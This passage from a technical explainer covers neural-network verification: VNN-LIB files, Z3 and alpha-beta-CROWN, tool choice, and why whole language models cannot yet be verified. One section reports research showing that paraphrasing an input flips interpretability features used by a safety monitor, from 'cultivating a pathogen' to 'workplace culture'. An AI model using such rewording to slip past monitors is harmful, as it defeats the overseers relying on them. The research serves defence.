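    lines += [f'(assert {v})' for v in violation]
    with open(path, 'w') as file:
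        file.write('\n'.join(lines) + '\n')

write_vnnlib('bound.vnnlib', [0.0, 0.0], [1.0, 1.0], 1, ['(>= Y_0 1.001)'])
```

As in Z3, the file describes a violation, so `unsat` means that the property holds. The limit is 1.001 because some tools don't accept strict inequalities. With `(>= Y_0 1.0)` the answer would be `sat`, since the output does reach 1. An `unsat` for this file therefore proves y < 1.001, not y ≤ 1. For a classifier, the violation is an "or" over the rival classes. If class 0 should win against two others, it reads:

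```
(or (and (>= Y_1 Y_0)) (and (>= Y_2 Y_0)))
```

Z3 can read the same file, which makes it possible to compare the two tools on a small network before trusting the specialised one on a large network:

```python
from z3 import parse_smt2_file
x = Reals('X_0 X_1')
s = Solver()
y = encode(layers, x, s)
s.add(y[0] == Real('Y_0'))
s.add(parse_smt2_file('bound.vnnlib'))
print(s.check())              # unsat
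```

The line that sets Y_0 equal to the network's output is essential. The VNN-LIB file doesn't contain the network, so without that line Z3 could give Y_0 any value and would return `sat`.

The export needs a test as well. This code runs the ONNX file on one input:

```python
import onnxruntime as ort
session = ort.InferenceSession('net.onnx')
name = session.get_inputs()[0].name
point = np.array([[1, 0]], dtype=np.float32)
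print(session.run(None, {name: point})[0])     # [[1.]]
```

It can also check a counterexample. Competition organisers do the same, ignoring the outputs that a tool reports and recomputing them from the inputs. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows that MATLAB users can run alpha-beta-CROWN on these two file types without leaving MATLAB.

Version 1.0 cannot relate two copies of a network, so users can check global robustness or monotonicity only by merging both copies into one larger network. Changing the network also helps when a property relates outputs to inputs, and one benchmark adds a connection that copies the inputs to the output layer for this purpose. Version 2.0, released in 2026, allows several networks and nonlinear conditions, and it has a formal grammar with ready-made parsers for Python, C++, Julia and OCaml. Four verifiers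 then found counterexamples for all 50 queries in a new benchmark on monotonicity in ACAS Xu networks. Ladner and colleagues report that tools handled most version 2.0 files and fell back to version 1.0 for constructs they did not support.

### Choosing a tool

| Query | Tool to try first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A few dozen ReLUs, or few unstable ones | Z3 | a few lines of Python, no graphics card |
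| Network combined with integers, arrays or program code | Z3 | one formula covers all of them |
| Can the output equal the threshold exactly? | Z3 | exact fractions |
| Hundreds of ReLUs and few inputs, as in ACAS Xu | alpha-beta-CROWN or PyRAT | both settled all 186 queries |
| Image classifier | alpha-beta-CROWN | most queries solved in the competition |
| Small network on which alpha-beta-CROWN times out | nnenum or partly exact mixed-integer solving | both settled images it could not |
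| Sigmoid, softmax or attention | alpha-beta-CROWN or PyRAT | they bound smooth functions |

Z3 also suits the early stage of a project, when the property being checked is still changing. Its unsat cores show which conditions a proof used, and a mistake in the specification usually shows up even on a network with ten neurons.

Simple methods often suffice for larger networks. SuperSimple, a 2026 entrant, only runs an attack to look for a counterexample and then bound propagation without splitting. It solved 1,551 of the 3,373 regular queries, so it makes sense to try an attack and a quick bound before a long search.

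Licences and numerical precision can also affect the choice of verifier. NeuralSAT uses Gurobi, which needs a licence, and alpha-beta-CROWN uses it only for some queries. PyRAT is closed source but free for academic research. Its developers say that its results remain sound despite floating-point rounding when it runs on a CPU without GPU acceleration.

### Why language models are out of reach

No verifier has proved that a whole modern language model is safe. There are several obstacles, and the number of parameters is not the worst. VGG16, an image classifier in the competition, has 138 million parameters, slightly more than the smallest version of the language model GPT-2. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG16 in 2026. Today's leading models are far larger than either.

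Attention is harder to verify, because linear bounds are much looser for its products and softmax than for a ReLU. The competition's two vision transformers, which are image classifiers with attention, each have fewer than 80,000 parameters, two or three layers, and simplified normalisation. Even so, alpha-beta-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 robustness properties in 2026.

One verifier, ACT, returned "proved" for all 200 instances in the benchmark. This result doesn't establish a real advance, because the benchmark's designers had removed the images for which an attack found a counterexample. A faulty verifier that always returned "proved" would score almost as well. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

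Text generation is also difficult to verify because a language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and feeds it back as input. A formula for a 200-token answer would therefore need 200 copies of the network, each depending on the choices before it. The alternative is an invariant, as for a loop in a program, but nobody knows how to write a condition that holds after every token and rules out a harmful answer.

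#### The missing definition of harm

Even a solver with unlimited computing power would need a formula that describes when a property is violated. For the ACAS Xu property "never choose clear of conflict", the formula compares the first score with the other four. "The answer is not harmful" cannot be written as a formula like this, because harm depends on what the text means, who reads it and what they do with it. For example, the same answer about a drug's maximum safe dose is useful to a nurse and dangerous to someone planning an overdose.

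One way round this is to use a second network to classify what is harmful. The safeNLP benchmark does this with two small classifiers, each with 30 inputs and 128 ReLUs, that sort sentences into two classes. One recognises people asking whether they are talking to a robot, and the other deals with medical questions to chatbots. For each sentence, the designers generated paraphrases, converted them to lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box containing them. The property to verify is that the classifier gives every point in the box the right class.

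In 2026, alpha-beta-CROWN settled all 1,080 queries, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. Each proof covers only the points inside the box, which may leave out paraphrases that nobody generated and contains many points that match no sentence. The proof also covers only the classifier, not what the chatbot writes after the classifier flags a question. If the classifier has learned the wrong idea of a medical question, the proof shows only that it applies that idea consistently.

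### Proofs about parts of a language model

Since whole models are too large, some researchers verify small models or pieces of large ones. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to output the largest number in a short list. They could do this because the task has a precise definition. They compared many proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seemed to require a better understanding of how the model worked. They identified a key obstacle to larger models, which is that small errors with no pattern add up from step to step.

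Other work concerns circuits, which are small parts of a network that account for a particular behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit on sample inputs, so it may fail on inputs they did not test. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) developed methods that find circuits in vision models with provable guarantees.

The most direct attempt to apply verification to language models is Ladner and Althoff's *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a model computes its output. A language model's neurons usually respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a replacement network that imitates one layer using features that are easier to label. A safety auditor could then read the active features and refuse a request if one of them means "pathogen". This works only if the replacement behaves like the original layer.

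Ladner and Althoff first attacked the replacements in five model families by paraphrasing the input. They compared the 20 most active features before and after, measuring overlap as the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. For one GPT-2 replacement, changing a single word to a synonym lowered the overlap to 0.27 in the worst layer, or about eight or nine shared features out of 20. After a full rewording it was 0.05, or about two shared features. In their main example, changing one word to a synonym changes the strongest features from "cultivating a pathogen" to "workplace culture".

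A neural-network verifier then bounded the difference between a layer and its replacement, using a query much like the one for the equivalence of two networks. The verifier searches a region containing the paraphrases for an input where the outputs differ by more than δ. A binary search over δ gives a proved upper bound on the largest difference, and attacks give a lower bound. In an early layer of GPT-2, the proved upper bound was below 1 in every coordinate, about as much as paraphrasing changes the model's own values. Both bounds rose in later layers, so the growing difference is not just due to looseness in the verifier.

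Training the replacement to be easier to verify reduced the proved bound by about 90% at layer 6. But only two or three of the top 20 features could be proved to stay in the top 20 under paraphrasing. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next word for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases.

Each of these bounds covers only one layer. To cover the whole model, the set of possible outputs of each block would have to fit inside the input set that the proof for the next block assumes. This condition does not hold yet, since at layer 6 of GPT-2 the assumed input set is about five times too small. Ladner and Althoff propose running the verifier for longer, enlarging the input sets, or retraining blocks of the model to be more robust.

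#### Reasons to expect more, and reasons for doubt

Recent progress gives some grounds for optimism. ACAS Xu properties that took hours to verify in 2017 now take seconds or minutes, and in two months an AI system wrote a verifier that beat all but one of its rivals. Developers can also change the network instead of the verifier. Replacement networks became much easier to verify after retraining, and whole models might too. A proof can also be useful without covering a whole chatbot. A filter, a controller or a single circuit is smaller, and its specification may be easier to write.

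However, training networks to be verifiable has so far reduced their accuracy. One of the best image classifiers trained this way gets 83.5% of small photographs right, and its answers are provably robust to a change of 2/255 per pixel for 66.0%. A similar network gets 41.2% right on a harder dataset. Losses of that size would be hard to accept in a general-purpose language model, although nobody has measured them in a model that large.

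Some properties are also false. If a model changes its answer when a synonym replaces a word, no verifier can prove that the answer stays the same, and a better one would only find the counterexample sooner. Even a faster verifier can only check a model against a formula. People still have to decide whether the formula captures what they mean by harm, and nobody has written one that does for open-ended conversation.
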